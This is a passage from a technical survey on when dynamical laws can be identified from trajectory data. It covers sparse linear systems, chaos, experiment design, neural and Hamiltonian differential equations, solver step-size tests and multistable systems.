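where k describes how well the wall conducts. Let the true value be 1, which makes the rows of A (−2, 1) and (1, −2). Now heat both rooms to 10 degrees. Then x₀ = (10, 10) and Ax₀ = (−10, −10), which is just −x₀. A vector that A merely rescales is an *eigenvector*, and a start on one always fails the condition when there are two or more variables. Here both temperatures fall as 10e⁻ᵗ, no heat crosses the wall, and every value of k fits. Even k = −1 does, although heat would then flow from the colder room to the warmer one.

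Heating only one room solves the problem, because (10, 0) and A(10, 0) = (−20, 10) are independent. After an hour the temperatures are far apart:

| Wall | First room | Second room |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 (true) | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| k = 0 (no exchange) | 3.7 | 0 |
| k = −1 (heat flows the wrong way) | 15.4 | −11.8 |

With more variables, a single trajectory from some initial conditions cannot show which variables affect which. *Identifiability Analysis of Linear Ordinary Differential Equation Systems with a Single Trajectory* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gives two three-variable systems that share a trajectory although all nine entries of their matrices differ. One matrix has four zeros and the other has two, none in the same position, and each zero means that one variable has no direct effect on the rate of change of another or of itself.

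A starting point chosen at random has no chance of lying exactly on an eigenvector, which is why researchers often say that almost all linear systems are identifiable from one trajectory. With noisy data, however, starting near an eigenvector is almost as bad as starting on one. Qiu and colleagues simulated a two-variable system in which one component decays at a rate of 0.5 and the other at a rate of 6, and took 101 readings with an error of about 0.01 each. From the start (1, 1), the squared error in the estimated matrix was 1.01. From (1.72, 1), which is almost on the slow eigenvector, it was 75.65, although the fitted curves looked reasonable in both cases. The eigenvalues of the second estimate match the slow decay almost exactly but replace the fast decay with growth at a rate of about 2.4, so the model's predictions would grow without bound from almost any other starting point.

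In large systems, some part of the matrix nearly always barely affects the trajectory. In an example with 100 separate components and a random start, Qiu and colleagues calculate that a typical component has a strength of about 0.8, while the weakest averages 0.012. Wang and colleagues prove that, for identifiable systems under mild conditions, the error of a least-squares fit shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of readings, so four times as many readings halve it. Their guarantee for evenly spaced readings excludes oscillating systems, because extra full cycles between readings could go undetected, like extra turns of a wheel photographed once a second.

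### Sparse systems

The claim about almost all linear systems also assumes that nearly every entry of A is nonzero. In many real networks, most entries are zero. In a gene network, for example, each gene affects only a few others. Casolo, Becker and Kilbertus (2025) show in *Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations* that such *sparse* systems can be unidentifiable from every starting point.

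Suppose two rows of A contain only zeros, so the variables x₁ and x₂ stay constant at 3 and 5. Then 5x₁ − 3x₂ is zero throughout the recording, and adding a multiple of it to any equation doesn't change the fit. If a third variable rises steadily, either x₁ or x₂ could be driving it. Starting the recording from a different state would only change the two constants, so the ambiguity would remain. Preferring sparse laws doesn't help either, because the two explanations are equally sparse.

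Casolo and colleagues give a formula for the chance of this if each entry is zero with probability p. In a system of n variables, the probability of being unidentifiable is at least

1 − (1 − pⁿ)ⁿ − npⁿ(1 − pⁿ)ⁿ⁻¹.

For ten variables, this comes to 29% when p is 0.8 and 91% when p is 0.9. In large systems, the change happens abruptly at about p = 1 − ln(n)/n. The paper cites a network of 1,690 poplar genes in which about 99.7% of the entries are zero, just above the threshold of 99.6%, and a network of *E. coli* genes that is also above the threshold.

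They also fitted simulated systems with SINDy and with a linear neural differential equation, and kept only the fits that reproduced the trajectory well. In general, the sparser the true matrix was, the more often the fitted matrix had zeros in the wrong places. SINDy did better on small, very sparse systems, but only because it sets small coefficients to zero, which is usually right when nearly all the true coefficients are zero.

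### Does discovery require chaos?

Some trajectories do determine a single law, even among very broad classes of candidates. In *When is a System Discoverable from Data?*, Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues (2025) asked which systems have at least one such trajectory. The paper's theorems are more qualified than its subtitle, *Discovery Requires Chaos*. The uniqueness results assume that every state variable is recorded without noise and, for a chaotic system, that the recording is unlimited in length.

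It has been proved that, among all continuous laws, a system is discoverable from one trajectory exactly when some trajectory comes arbitrarily close to every state in the region considered. Chaotic systems can have such a trajectory, and so can a system that moves steadily around a doughnut-shaped surface on a path that never closes.

Scientists usually have smoother laws in mind, built from functions such as polynomials, sines and exponentials. These are *analytic* functions, whose values on any small patch determine them everywhere. A trajectory can single out one analytic law without going everywhere, as long as it doesn't lie entirely within a set where some nonzero analytic function vanishes. In three dimensions such a set is at most a surface, with dimension 2. The attractor of the Lorenz system is a fractal with a dimension of about 2.06, which is too high to fit within such a surface.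 One perfect recording therefore singles out the Lorenz equations among all analytic laws.

If a system has an analytic conserved quantity, no single trajectory can identify its law among analytic ones. The reason is the same as with the ball: the conserved quantity minus its recorded value is zero throughout the recording. A frictionless double pendulum is chaotic when it swings widely, but it conserves energy, so chaos isn't always sufficient for one trajectory to identify the law.

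One perfect recording can sometimes be enough to determine the law. Shumaylov and colleagues give the example of a damped oscillation, whose state spirals in towards rest. The spiral crosses every line through the resting point infinitely often, at points ever closer to rest, and an analytic function that is zero at all those crossings must be zero along the whole line. The difference between any two analytic laws that fit the spiral is such a function, so the two laws must be the same. A real recording would contain only a few turns of the spiral before noise hid the rest.

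Chaos is a common, and perhaps the most robust, way for a trajectory to become rich enough. Shumaylov and colleagues also prove that small measurement errors lead to small errors in the law, provided that the system is chaotic and mixes its states quickly, and that the law is built from a fixed, finite list of terms. In their simulations of Lorenz-96, a simple model of the atmosphere, models began to predict well outside their training data at the point where a stronger driving force made the system chaotic. They also note that most benchmarks for equation discovery consist of chaotic systems. If so, published success rates probably overstate how well these methods would work on machines, which engineers design not to be chaotic.

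### What assumptions can add

Knowing part of the physics leaves fewer candidate laws. If the ball's acceleration depends only on its position, the rival laws built from its energy are ruled out, because their added term contains the velocity. If the force is also analytic, its values over one swing determine it everywhere. One small swing would then be enough to find the law of a pendulum, but only with perfect data, because extending a function far beyond the measured range greatly magnifies tiny errors.

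Shumaylov and colleagues prove that a known conservation law can restore uniqueness, using an oscillator like the ball as their example. They also restrict the candidates to vector fields with a skew-symmetric Jacobian. In two dimensions, this restriction leaves only steady rotation plus a constant drift, which three numbers describe completely. The restriction therefore contributes more to uniqueness in this example than the conservation law does.

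Holler and Morina (2026), in *On uniqueness in structured model learning*, study the more common situation in which scientists know most of an equation and want to learn a missing term. One of their examples is a substance that a current carries along while it reacts:

∂u/∂t = φ ∂u/∂x + f(u).

Here u is the concentration, φ describes the current, and a neural network learns the unknown reaction term f. Knowing the form of the transport term helps a great deal, because the network then only has to learn how the reaction depends on concentration, and one recording can cover a wide range of concentrations.

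Holler and Morina prove that, with complete and noise-free measurements, their method has a single answer, which is the solution that fits the data and minimises a chosen penalty. The penalty includes the size of f and its steepest slope. As they point out, even perfect data determine f only at the values of u that occur. If the recorded concentrations run from 0 to 2, the learned reaction rate at 3 comes from the penalty, and the real rate may be quite different. Morina, Scholl and Holler (2026), in *Symbolic Recovery of PDEs from Measurement Data*, obtain a similar result for networks that produce readable formulas. These networks recover some law that fits, but they are guaranteed to recover the true one only under an additional identifiability condition.

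### Experiments that separate the candidates

An assumption may be wrong, so it is better to run another experiment where possible. Yuan and Liu calculate how well one would distinguish gravity from a spring for the circling object. They take the circle's radius as the unit of length and choose the unit of time so that one orbit takes about 6.3 units. Observing the circular orbit, however many times, leaves a 50% chance of choosing the wrong law. If someone instead releases the object from rest at radius 2, gravity would initially accelerate it by 1/4 and the spring by 2. At time 0.4, the two predicted distances differ by 0.138. With a measurement error of 0.1, a single release leads to the wrong law about 25% of the time, and the average of 16 releases does so only 0.3% of the time.

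The details of the experiment matter a great deal. This is how many releases from rest it takes to get the error rate down to 1%, with one measurement per release:

| Released at radius | Measured at time | Releases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 679 |
| 1.5 | 0.4 | 32 |
| 2.0 | 0.2 | 179 |
| 2.0 | 0.4 | 12 |
| 2.0 | 0.6 | 3 |

Releasing the object from a radius of about 1.03 and measuring it only at time 0.6 cannot distinguish the two laws. The spring pulls harder at first, but gravity pulls harder once the object is inside radius 1, and the two predictions coincide at time 0.6. Adding a measurement at time 0.3 can distinguish them, but the difference is so small that detecting it would take 22,772 releases, which may be too many to be practical.

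The release also distinguishes only between these two laws. As Yuan and Liu say, a wider class of laws may contain others that agree with both the circle and the release, in which case more experiments are needed.

Changing the starting point cannot resolve some ambiguities, because they come from the instrument. Suppose a heater warms a room according to dx/dt = −x + gu, where x is the temperature, u is the heater's setting and g is its unknown strength. A thermometer of unknown sensitivity c shows cx. A heater twice as strong with a thermometer half as sensitive gives the same readings for every possible sequence of settings. A model could therefore predict all these readings perfectly and still have the heater's strength wrong by a factor of two. Checking the thermometer against a known temperature helps. In Yuan and Liu's simulation of an equivalent system, the average squared error in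 the law stayed at 0.0076 without such a reference, no matter how much data they allowed. With 1,024 reference readings, it fell to 0.0000025.

Yuan and Liu prove that experimenters can recover the law as accurately as they like if and only if, for every pair of different laws, some available experiment can distinguish the two. The proof assumes, among other conditions, a correctly specified class of laws and known random noise. For a system with one variable, if only limits on the law's size and steepness are known, halving the typical error takes about 32 times as much measurement, or 8 times as much if an instrument can measure rates of change directly. These guarantees also require control over how each motion starts, so they don't extend to a model that learns only from video.

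## Neural differential equations on predator–prey cycles and oscillators

A neural network can approximate almost any vector field, so what it learns away from the recorded trajectories depends on the method's *inductive bias*, the kind of solution the method tends to produce when several fit the data. Researchers have tested neural differential equations on animal populations, pendulums and springs, sometimes building in extra physics to strengthen that bias.

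### Training through a solver

A neural differential equation has the form dz/dt = f(z), where z is the state and f is a neural network. As *Exact Fixed-Point Constraints in Neural-ODEs* (2026) points out, the data are usually trajectories, not direct measurements of the rates of change, so training requires a numerical solver rather than ordinary curve fitting. The network starts as a random vector field. The program integrates it from a recorded state, compares the result with later measurements and adjusts the network to shrink the difference, repeating these steps thousands of times.

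A model with one adjustable number shows how training works. Suppose a room starts 10 degrees warmer than the outdoors and is 3.7 degrees warmer an hour later. The model is dx/dt = −ax, where x is the temperature difference, and the first guess is a = 0.5. Integrating it over the hour gives 10e⁻⁰·⁵, or about 6.1 degrees, which is 2.4 degrees too warm. Near this guess, the prediction falls by about 6.1 degrees per unit of a, so a should go up by about 0.39. The new value, 0.89, gives 4.1 degrees, and a second correction brings a to 0.99, close to the true value of 1. A network may have tens of thousands of adjustable numbers. The program uses the same kind of slope to correct each one, but in much smaller steps.

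### Predator–prey cycles that fail to close

The Lotka–Volterra equations describe a population x of prey and a population y of predators:

dx/dt = αx − βxy,  dy/dt = δxy − γy.

Left alone, the prey multiply at the rate α and the predators die out at the rate γ. Encounters between them, in proportion to xy, reduce the prey and feed the predators. When prey are plentiful the predators increase, the prey then decline, the predators starve and the prey recover. Throughout the cycle, the quantity

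H = δx − γ ln x + βy − α ln y

stays constant. Its rate of change is (δx − γ)(α − βy) + (βy − α)(δx − γ), and the two products cancel. Each trajectory is therefore a closed loop around the point where the populations balance, x = γ/δ and y = α/β, and the starting populations determine which loop it is. Larger loops take longer, as wider swings do for a pendulum.

*MPINeuralODE* trained a standard neural differential equation, with about 67,000 parameters, on simulated predator–prey cycles from 32 starting points. The model's mean squared error was 1.31 when it started from populations typical of its training data and 20.46 when it started from new ones. From the new starting points, it predicted spirals that sometimes crossed the axes, which would mean a negative number of animals.

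A small error in the learned vector field would be expected to produce spirals. The error pushes the path outwards at some points on a loop and inwards at others, and the loop closes only if these pushes cancel exactly over a full cycle. Nothing in the training makes them cancel. The true system has no attractor to pull a stray path back, so any net push accumulates from cycle to cycle. If the loop widens by 2% per cycle, it doubles in size in 35 cycles.

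There is also a general limit on how fast errors can grow. Let ε be the largest error in the learned rates of change along the predicted path, and let L be a limit on how steeply the true rates vary from one state to another. After time t, the error in the state is at most

ε(eᴸᵗ − 1)/L.

With L = 1 and ε = 0.01, this allows an error of 1.5 after five time units. But ε refers to the predicted path, so it may be far larger than the training error once a rollout leaves the region of the training data.

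### Why one error figure is not enough

*MPINeuralODE* recommends reporting every model's error from new starting points, its accumulated error over several cycles, and its drift in a conserved quantity, here H. The first two compare positions at each moment, so they don't distinguish errors in timing from errors in the shape of the path. A model whose rates of change are all exactly 5% too large follows the true loops and keeps H constant, but it gets steadily further ahead, like the pendulum model with the wrong length. A model that slowly spirals could have the same average error, but its H would drift.

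An error figure from familiar starting points can be worse than uninformative, since it may favour the wrong model:

| Model | Error, familiar starts | Error, new starts | Drift in H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 1.31 | 20.46 | 1.08 |
| With a physics term | 2.68 | 16.56 | 0.940 |
| With more varied starts | 2.66 | 16.10 | 0.943 |
| With both | 3.31 | 15.63 | 0.926 |
| True equations, four constants fitted | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0035 |

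Of the four networks, the standard one is best on familiar starts and worst on everything else.

The paper recommends the network with both additions and says it recovers the closed loops, but this is hard to reconcile with the reported drift. Drift is the average change in H relative to its starting value, and it is 93% even for this network. For each of the five models, the error for new starts is also identical to the error for long runs, so the three-part report contains only two separate results.

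The paper says the method needs no knowledge of the governing equations, but its physics term compares the network's rates of change with those of the true Lotka–Volterra equations. The network trained without this term, but with more varied starting points, still reduced the error by 21%, compared with 24% for both additions together. It was trained on 128 starting points at a time, drawn from a wider range, so much of the improvement may come from training data that covers more of the phase plane.

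Checking a conserved quantity separately is still good advice, but it requires knowing one, which may not be possible when the system's law is unknown.

### When a new starting point is not really new

Ioannou, Liò and Cicuta (2026), in *An Empirical Investigation of Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression for Dynamical Systems*, mapped a model's error over a range of starting points for a simulated cart-pole, a pole hinged to a cart that slides along a rail. No one pushed the cart, and friction in the hinge gradually brought the pole to rest. The network trained on one second of noisy motion from each starting point in a rectangular region of angles and angular speeds.

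The error was low inside the block, as expected, but it was about as low in some regions well outside, where starting points tended to lie on the same trajectories as the training data. A prediction from such a point continues a motion the network was trained on. A test with hundreds of new starting points could therefore be quite easy if most of them lead through states the training data already covers.

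Ioannou and colleagues conclude that a training set should sample varied behaviour rather than simply many starting points. The map makes this plausible but doesn't test it directly. A direct test would compare training on many similar starting points with training on a few varied ones. Ioannou and colleagues did make a related comparison, using a model of how *E. coli* bacteria adjust to a change of nutrients. Taking 100 readings per hour instead of 5 made no significant difference to the error over eight hours, so denser recordings of the same behaviour added little.

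In another test on the bacteria, a network trained on two switches to richer nutrients predicted a switch to poorer ones with errors below 5%. Every switch ended at the same nutrient level, so the equations were the same each time and the earlier nutrients only determined the starting state. The recordings were also damped oscillations, which overshoot the resting state, so the training data probably included some states on the other side of it.

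Neural differential equations can remain accurate when parameters change if the training covers the parameter range closely enough. *A conservative latent neural ODE for stiff collisional-radiative plasma kinetics* (2026) withheld 37 of 370 combinations of density and temperature from training. The median error was 0.0038 at these and 0.0037 at the trained combinations. But all 37 came from the interior of the grid, so the test did not include conditions outside the training range.

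### Networks that conserve energy

A *Hamiltonian network* prevents spirals by construction. It takes in a position q and a momentum p and outputs a single number, H. The vector field then comes from the slopes of H by Hamilton's rules, dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q. Along any path, H changes at the rate

(∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0.

A rollout therefore stays on one contour of H, apart from small solver errors, and traces a closed loop if that contour is closed. Predator–prey cycles also fit this scheme if the modeller knows to replace the populations x and y with their logarithms, u = ln x and v = ln y, because then du/dt = −∂H/∂v and dv/dt = ∂H/∂u.

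The network conserves the H it learned, which may be wrong, just as the pendulum polynomial conserved its own energy but got the periods wrong. Li, Yang and Allen-Blanchette (2026), in *Improving Hamiltonian Learning Through Local Energy Decomposition*, tested predictions at energies above the training range. In their units, a pendulum needs an energy of 2 to go over the top. They trained on energies from 0.05 to 4, using exact rates of change, and tested at 6 and 8. They measured error by dividing the squared error at the end of a rollout by the variance of the true motion, so a value around 1 means the prediction is about as bad as always guessing the average.

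An ordinary Hamiltonian network had an error of 0.000027 from new starting points within the training range of energies, and an error of 1.3 from starting points above that range. The test above the range is harder than it appears from the energies alone, because the network has to extrapolate for the whole rollout. At an energy of 6, the pendulum's momentum never falls below 2.83, the most it can reach at an energy of 4.

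Li and colleagues' own network splits the energy into kinetic and potential parts. For the pendulum, the kinetic part is p² times a learned function of the angle. The network doesn't need to extrapolate to faster rotation, because the formula already has the right dependence on momentum and the training covered every angle. The table compares the two networks on three of the paper's systems.

| System | Ordinary, in range | Ordinary, above range | Split, in range | Split, above range |
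|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Double pendulum | 0.043 | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Chain of masses and springs | 0.20 | 1.8 | 0.0049 | 0.065 |

In the chain, higher energies also stretch the springs further than in training, so the split network has to extrapolate the springs' energy. Its error rises 13-fold. On the pendulum, one network succeeds where the other fails because it makes a correct assumption about how energy depends on momentum. Conservation can't explain the difference, since both networks conserve an energy.

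### When energy is not conserved

A *Lagrangian network* works in a similar way, but it outputs a Lagrangian L from positions and velocities. For one coordinate, solving the Euler–Lagrange equation for the acceleration gives

q̈ = (∂L/∂q − q̇ ∂²L/∂q∂q̇) / (∂²L/∂q̇²).

Like Hills and colleagues' program, the Lagrangian network in *Machine-Learning Non-Conservative Dynamics for New-Physics Detection* can't describe friction. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained it on a double pendulum with weak friction, which loses very roughly 45% of its energy during the 30 time units of training data. The network could not fit even this recording, and its predicted energy stayed constant. A plain network with no physics built in fitted the recording and predicted a short stretch beyond it.

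A failure this obvious does little harm, because anyone who looks at the training error will notice it. The more dangerous case is a false assumption that fits the data. Liu and colleagues give an example with a mass on a spring and friction of constant strength:

q̈ = −q − ½ sgn(q̇),

where sgn(q̇) is 1 for motion to the right and −1 for motion to the left. If the data include only motion to the right, the friction is a constant push to the left, which a Lagrangian can represent by an extra term, −½q. The network then fits almost perfectly. When the mass moves left, real friction pushes it to the right, but the model still pushes it to the left and speeds it up.

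To fix this, they add a second, unrestricted network for whatever the Lagrangian can't account for. Training penalises its use by minimising the remaining error plus λ times the size of the second network's force. Assigning friction to the second network gives a lower total than leaving it as error if λ is below 1, and a higher one if λ is above 1. A sudden jump in the error at λ = 1 therefore shows that some force doesn't conserve energy, if the data cover motion in both directions.

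On the double pendulum, the combination predicted the loss of energy better than either network alone. It also estimated the friction coefficient as 0.018, compared with the true value of 0.02. Liu and colleagues had to supply the terms of the Lagrangian by hand to get that result, and without them the method found no meaningful formula.

### One unknown part in a known equation

Often the equation of motion is known except for one part. The motion of a solid or a fluid follows from the stresses inside it, but the law relating stress to deformation differs between materials. In *Learning Neural Constitutive Laws From Motion Observations for Generalizable PDE Dynamics*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2023) kept the known equation of motion and used neural networks only for that law. They also built in the facts that rotating an object doesn't change its properties and that an undeformed object has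 no stress.

Training used a single simulated recording for each of four materials (jelly, sand, plasticine and water), in which a cube of the material moves in a box. The tests covered runs twice as long, new velocities and new shapes. The average squared error was 0.00019, compared with 0.12 for a network that had to learn the whole motion. The comparison somewhat disadvantages that network, since its developers had used at least a thousand recordings for similar tasks.

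One recording was enough because it contained so many examples of the unknown material law. The cube had 1,000 particles, followed for 1,000 time steps, and every particle obeys the same law at every step. Ma and colleagues then simulated a dragon-shaped body of water with over a million particles, and the result looked faithful to a conventional simulation. Although the shape was new, each small piece of water presumably deformed in much the same ways as in the cube.

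In the same experiments, a built-in assumption helped on one material and hurt on another. An earlier method also learned only the material law, but it assumed that materials always spring back. On jelly, which does spring back, it was more accurate on a new shape than Ma and colleagues' method, with an error of 0.000056 against 0.00041. On plasticine, which keeps its dents, its error rose to 0.28. Its error on the plasticine training recording was already 0.19, so here too the false assumption was visible before any test.

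### The step-size test

A solver advances in small time steps, and a network can learn to compensate for the solver's errors instead of learning the law. The simplest solver, Euler's method, follows the current rate of change in a straight line for one step of length h:

new state = old state + h × rate of change.

Take the oscillator dx/dt = y, dy/dt = −x, whose state moves in a circle. Each straight step leaves the circle slightly, and with h = 0.1 it increases the distance from the centre by 0.5%. Now train a linear network through this solver, on exact data spaced 0.1 apart. The field that fits perfectly is

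dx/dt = −0.050x + 0.998y,  dy/dt = −0.998x − 0.050y.

The learned terms with 0.050 act as friction, which the real system does not have. They pull the state inwards and, at steps of 0.1, exactly cancel the solver's outward drift, so the predictions are flawless. With much smaller steps, the drift disappears but the pull remains, and the oscillation shrinks by about 27% per cycle.

This suggests a test that needs no new training. *Learning Continuous Models for Continuous Physics* (Krishnapriyan, Queiruga and colleagues, 2022) adapted it from the standard checks on numerical solvers. The test runs the trained model with smaller and smaller time steps and compares the results with the true motion. The error should fall and then level off if the network has learned a continuous law, but if it has learned a map for one step size, the error should be lowest at that size and higher at smaller or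 larger steps.

Networks trained with Euler's method failed the test on the oscillator, a pendulum, the Lotka–Volterra equations and a swirling flow. Identical networks passed when trained with RK4, which samples the vector field four times per step. For the oscillator, the calculation above explains the difference, because the field that compensates for RK4's errors is within one part in a million of the true one.

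The network that failed the test also failed from new starting points. Krishnapriyan and colleagues released the pendulum from angles absent from the training data and ran both networks with steps of 0.001. The Euler-trained network soon left the true paths, while the RK4-trained one followed them closely. SINDy had the same problem when it estimated rates of change from the differences between neighbouring readings, and a more accurate estimate fixed it.

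Laird and Clark (2026), in *Unlocking Temporal Generalization in Hamiltonian Video Dynamics Models*, argue that testing a model only at small time steps is too easy, because a model that has memorised a smooth curve can also interpolate between readings. They recommend predicting at intervals longer than those in training. A model that has learned the continuous law will fail there only because the solver's step is too long, so dividing the interval into shorter steps should correct its predictions, but would not help a model that has memorised a fixed-step map.

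Their model, trained on video of an oscillating mass at intervals of 0.4, drifted out of phase with the motion at intervals of up to 1.5. Splitting each interval into four steps almost removed the error. A quarter of 1.5 is 0.375, which is close to the training interval, so this result alone could also come from a field tuned to steps of about 0.4. The model's accuracy at intervals of 0.1 and 0.2 makes that less likely.

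Krishnapriyan and colleagues state that a model can pass their test without having learned the true law, because the test only shows that the model has learned some continuous law. The standard predator–prey network would probably pass. Its training used an adaptive solver, which shortens its steps until the numerical error is tiny. The spirals therefore come from the learned vector field and would remain however small the steps were.

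## Systems that can settle in more than one state

In the predator–prey tests, errors in the learned vector field built up cycle by cycle. In a multistable system, a small error near the edge of a basin can send a prediction to the wrong attractor, where it stays. The training data may also come from a single basin, so the model has to predict an attractor that is missing from the data.

### One formula for two dips

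A common test uses a damped Duffing oscillator with two wells, which behaves like a ball with friction on the two-dip track. With x for position and v for velocity, one version is

dx/dt = v,  dv/dt = x − 0.1x³ − 0.5v.

The ball can rest wherever x − 0.1x³ is zero, which is at the top of the hump (x = 0) and at the bottoms of the two dips (x = −3.16 and x = 3.16). The slightest push dislodges it from the top of the hump. If every training trajectory ends in the left dip, a model must predict which starting states lead to the right dip in order to pass the test.

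In principle, data from the left can be enough, because one formula covers the whole track. Let s be the ball's distance to the right of the left dip's bottom. Apart from friction, its acceleration is then

−2s + 0.95s² − 0.1s³.

The first term alone would describe an ordinary spring. The second weakens the pull on the side towards the hump, and the third creates the second dip. But if the ball stays within 0.3 of the bottom, the third term never makes up more than about half a per cent of the acceleration. A recording of small swings therefore contains hardly any evidence of a second dip.

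Wide swings contain much more, partly because the left dip's basin extends well into the right half of the track. For example, a ball that passes the bottom of the right dip at a speed of 5, heading left, crosses the hump at about 2.8 and then loses too much energy to come back, so its starting state belongs to the left basin. Training data from one basin can therefore include fast motion through the other dip if the experimenters choose a wide enough range of starting states.

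### Errors that cover every basin

Göring and colleagues surveyed 59 papers on learning dynamical systems from data and counted only three uses of explicitly multistable test systems. Their framework has two error measures, both averaged over starting states in all basins.

For each starting state, the *statistical error* measures how far the model's states would have to shift to match the real ones. The Lorenz test by Park and colleagues uses a similar measure, but this one is averaged over many random directions. If a model sends every ball to the left dip, its final state is off by 6.3 units whenever the ball really ends in the right dip, or about 4 units when averaged over all directions. Half the starting states lead to the right dip, so the statistical error averages about 2.

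The *topological error* is the share of starting states from which the model ends in the wrong kind of motion or in the wrong place. The test compares the model's Lyapunov exponents, the rates at which small differences between neighbouring trajectories grow or shrink, with the true ones. The signs of the exponents must be right, the largest must be within 25% of the true value, and the final states must lie close to the real ones. The model that has only a left dip gets an error of one half. The error shows up only in its final positions, because the two dips are mirror images with the same exponents.

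Göring and colleagues prove that if a model lacks an attractor, both errors are proportional to the size of that attractor's basin. Missing an attractor with a tiny basin therefore adds little to either error, even if that attractor matters most in practice.

These errors also let us define *learnable*. Suppose the training data come from some basins and the test data from the others. The problem is strictly learnable for a class of models if every model in the class with zero error on the training basins also has zero error on the test basins. Otherwise, we can ask what share of the models that fit the training basins perfectly also get the test basins right. One model that fits the training basins but fails on the test basins is enough to rule out strict learnability, so some methods may still usually solve a problem that isn't strictly learnable.

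### SINDy and the missing cubic term

SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics) is a method that Brunton, Proctor and Kutz introduced in 2016. It estimates the rates of change from neighbouring readings, then calculates every term in its library at every reading. For the oscillator, a library of all powers and products of x and v up to the third degree has ten terms, from the constant 1 to x³ and v³. A least-squares fit gives each term a coefficient. SINDy sets the small coefficients to zero, fits the remaining terms again, and repeats this until the list of terms stops changing.

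With good data, the fitted equation for the oscillator's acceleration is x − 0.1x³ − 0.5v. Göring and colleagues dropped coefficients smaller than 0.01 in magnitude. A cut-off of 0.2 would have removed the cubic term, and the second dip with it.

With the cubic library, SINDy reconstructed both of the Duffing oscillator's basins from data in one. It did the same for a system with two chaotic attractors, given a quadratic library that contained the right terms. When the Duffing library lacked the cubic term, the result was correct only near the training data. Without that term, the model's acceleration for a ball at rest can be zero in at most two places, but the real oscillator has three resting positions. A quadratic that closely matches the true acceleration around the left dip puts the hump at x = −1.05 instead of 0. Beyond that point, the model's acceleration to the right keeps increasing,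 so a ball that clears the hump never stops.

The first of the two main theorems applies when the library contains the right terms. One suitable trajectory from one basin is then enough to determine the law in all of them. A trajectory is suitable if no weighted sum of the library terms is zero all along it, which is essentially the uniqueness criterion of Scholl and colleagues. Göring and colleagues illustrate this with a system that has two closed cycles, one of them a circle of radius 1. Because x² + y² − 1 is zero everywhere on the circle, SINDy could not recover the law from that cycle even with a correct library, but it could from the other cycle.

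This condition is easy to check on data, but the condition on the library isn't, as the pendulum polynomial showed. For systems such as the brain or the climate, polynomials are at best a convenient simplification. A library that can't fit the training basin probably lacks something important. Adding many terms to be safe doesn't solve the problem, because a larger library has more combinations of terms that vanish on the data.

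### Infinitely many models that fit one basin

The second theorem applies to models flexible enough to approximate any smooth vector field, such as large neural networks. Infinitely many such models fit one basin perfectly but are wrong in another.

The proof constructs these models by altering the true vector field in a small patch of the right basin, away from the bottom of the dip. Inside the patch, new arrows lead to a new resting point and blend smoothly into the old arrows at the edge. Nothing changes in the left basin, so the altered field still fits all the data from there, but a ball released near the new resting point now stops in the patch. There are infinitely many places to put the resting point, and each gives a different wrong model.

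The theorem doesn't show that training will produce one of these wrong models, because the same class also contains the true law. Finding out which model a method's inductive bias favours requires experiments.

### Fifty trainings per method

Göring and colleagues tested three kinds of model on the oscillator: a neural differential equation, a recurrent network, and a *reservoir computer*, which is a recurrent network with fixed random weights where training adjusts only the output layer. They trained each kind 50 times on four trajectories from one basin. The models reproduced the training trajectories, but all three failed in the other basin. The same happened with the two chaotic attractors, where the neural differential equations also produced trajectories that diverged to infinity from many starting states.

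When the training data included both basins, all three kinds of model learned both, with statistical errors between 0.0014 and 0.0027, so the models were large enough for the task. For the recurrent network, the amount of data wasn't the problem either, since adding data from the same basin left the error in the other basin high, while a modest amount of data from both quickly reduced it.

In one experiment, researchers took 20 recurrent networks that had already learned both basins and retrained each of them 20 times on data from only one basin. The error in that basin hardly changed, but the error in the other grew about 20-fold. Retraining had therefore moved the networks away from a correct solution. Networks that had learned a six-variable model of the atmosphere with two chaotic attractors also lost the second attractor in this way.

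Göring and colleagues propose several causes, including the network's initial weights. Every untrained recurrent network they examined had a single resting state when its weights were the small random values that researchers normally use. Larger initial weights produced more attractors but made the networks almost impossible to train.

Another cause is how the training error changes with the weights. Around a network that had learned both basins, changing the weights raised the error in about 172 directions on average and left it flat in 182. With the data from one basin removed, only 103 directions raised the error and 311 were flat. Training can move the weights along flat directions without raising the error, and the network can lose the second basin along the way. Networks that covered both basins also sat in narrower valleys of the error, while gradient descent, which adjusts the weights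 in small downhill steps, tends to settle in wide ones.

These explanations may be right for recurrent networks, but they can't account for all the failures. Reservoir computers also failed in the same experiment, and a single least-squares calculation sets their output layer, so their training involves no gradual descent that could drift or tend toward wide valleys in the loss.

### Three magnets and a reservoir

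The magnetic pendulum is a harder test. An iron bob hangs above three magnets at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1. Gravity pulls the bob towards the centre, each magnet attracts it, and friction gradually slows it down. For the x direction, the law is

d²x/dt² = −ω²x − a dx/dt + Σ (xᵢ − x)/Dᵢ³,

where ω is the pendulum's natural frequency, a is the friction and Dᵢ is the distance from the bob to magnet i, whose position is xᵢ. The equation for y has the same form. The bob ends up at rest close to one of the magnets, but it may wander erratically between them first. Far from the magnets, the three basins interweave so finely that a tiny change in the starting position can change the outcome.

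To see why this is difficult for a reservoir computer, it helps to know how one works. Its network has a few hundred or a few thousand nodes, and their activities form a list r. At each time step the network receives an input u and updates itself:

new r = (1 − α)r + α tanh(Ar + Bu + b).

The connections A, the input weights B and the offsets b are fixed random numbers, and α sets how quickly the activities respond. The tanh function returns values between −1 and 1. In training, u is the recorded motion. The program saves the activities at every step, then finds the output weights W for which Wr best matches the recording. To make a forecast, it feeds Wr back in as the next input.

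The reservoir's activities depend on past inputs as well as the current one, so before forecasting from a new starting state, the user has to *warm up* the reservoir with a stretch of real data from that trajectory.

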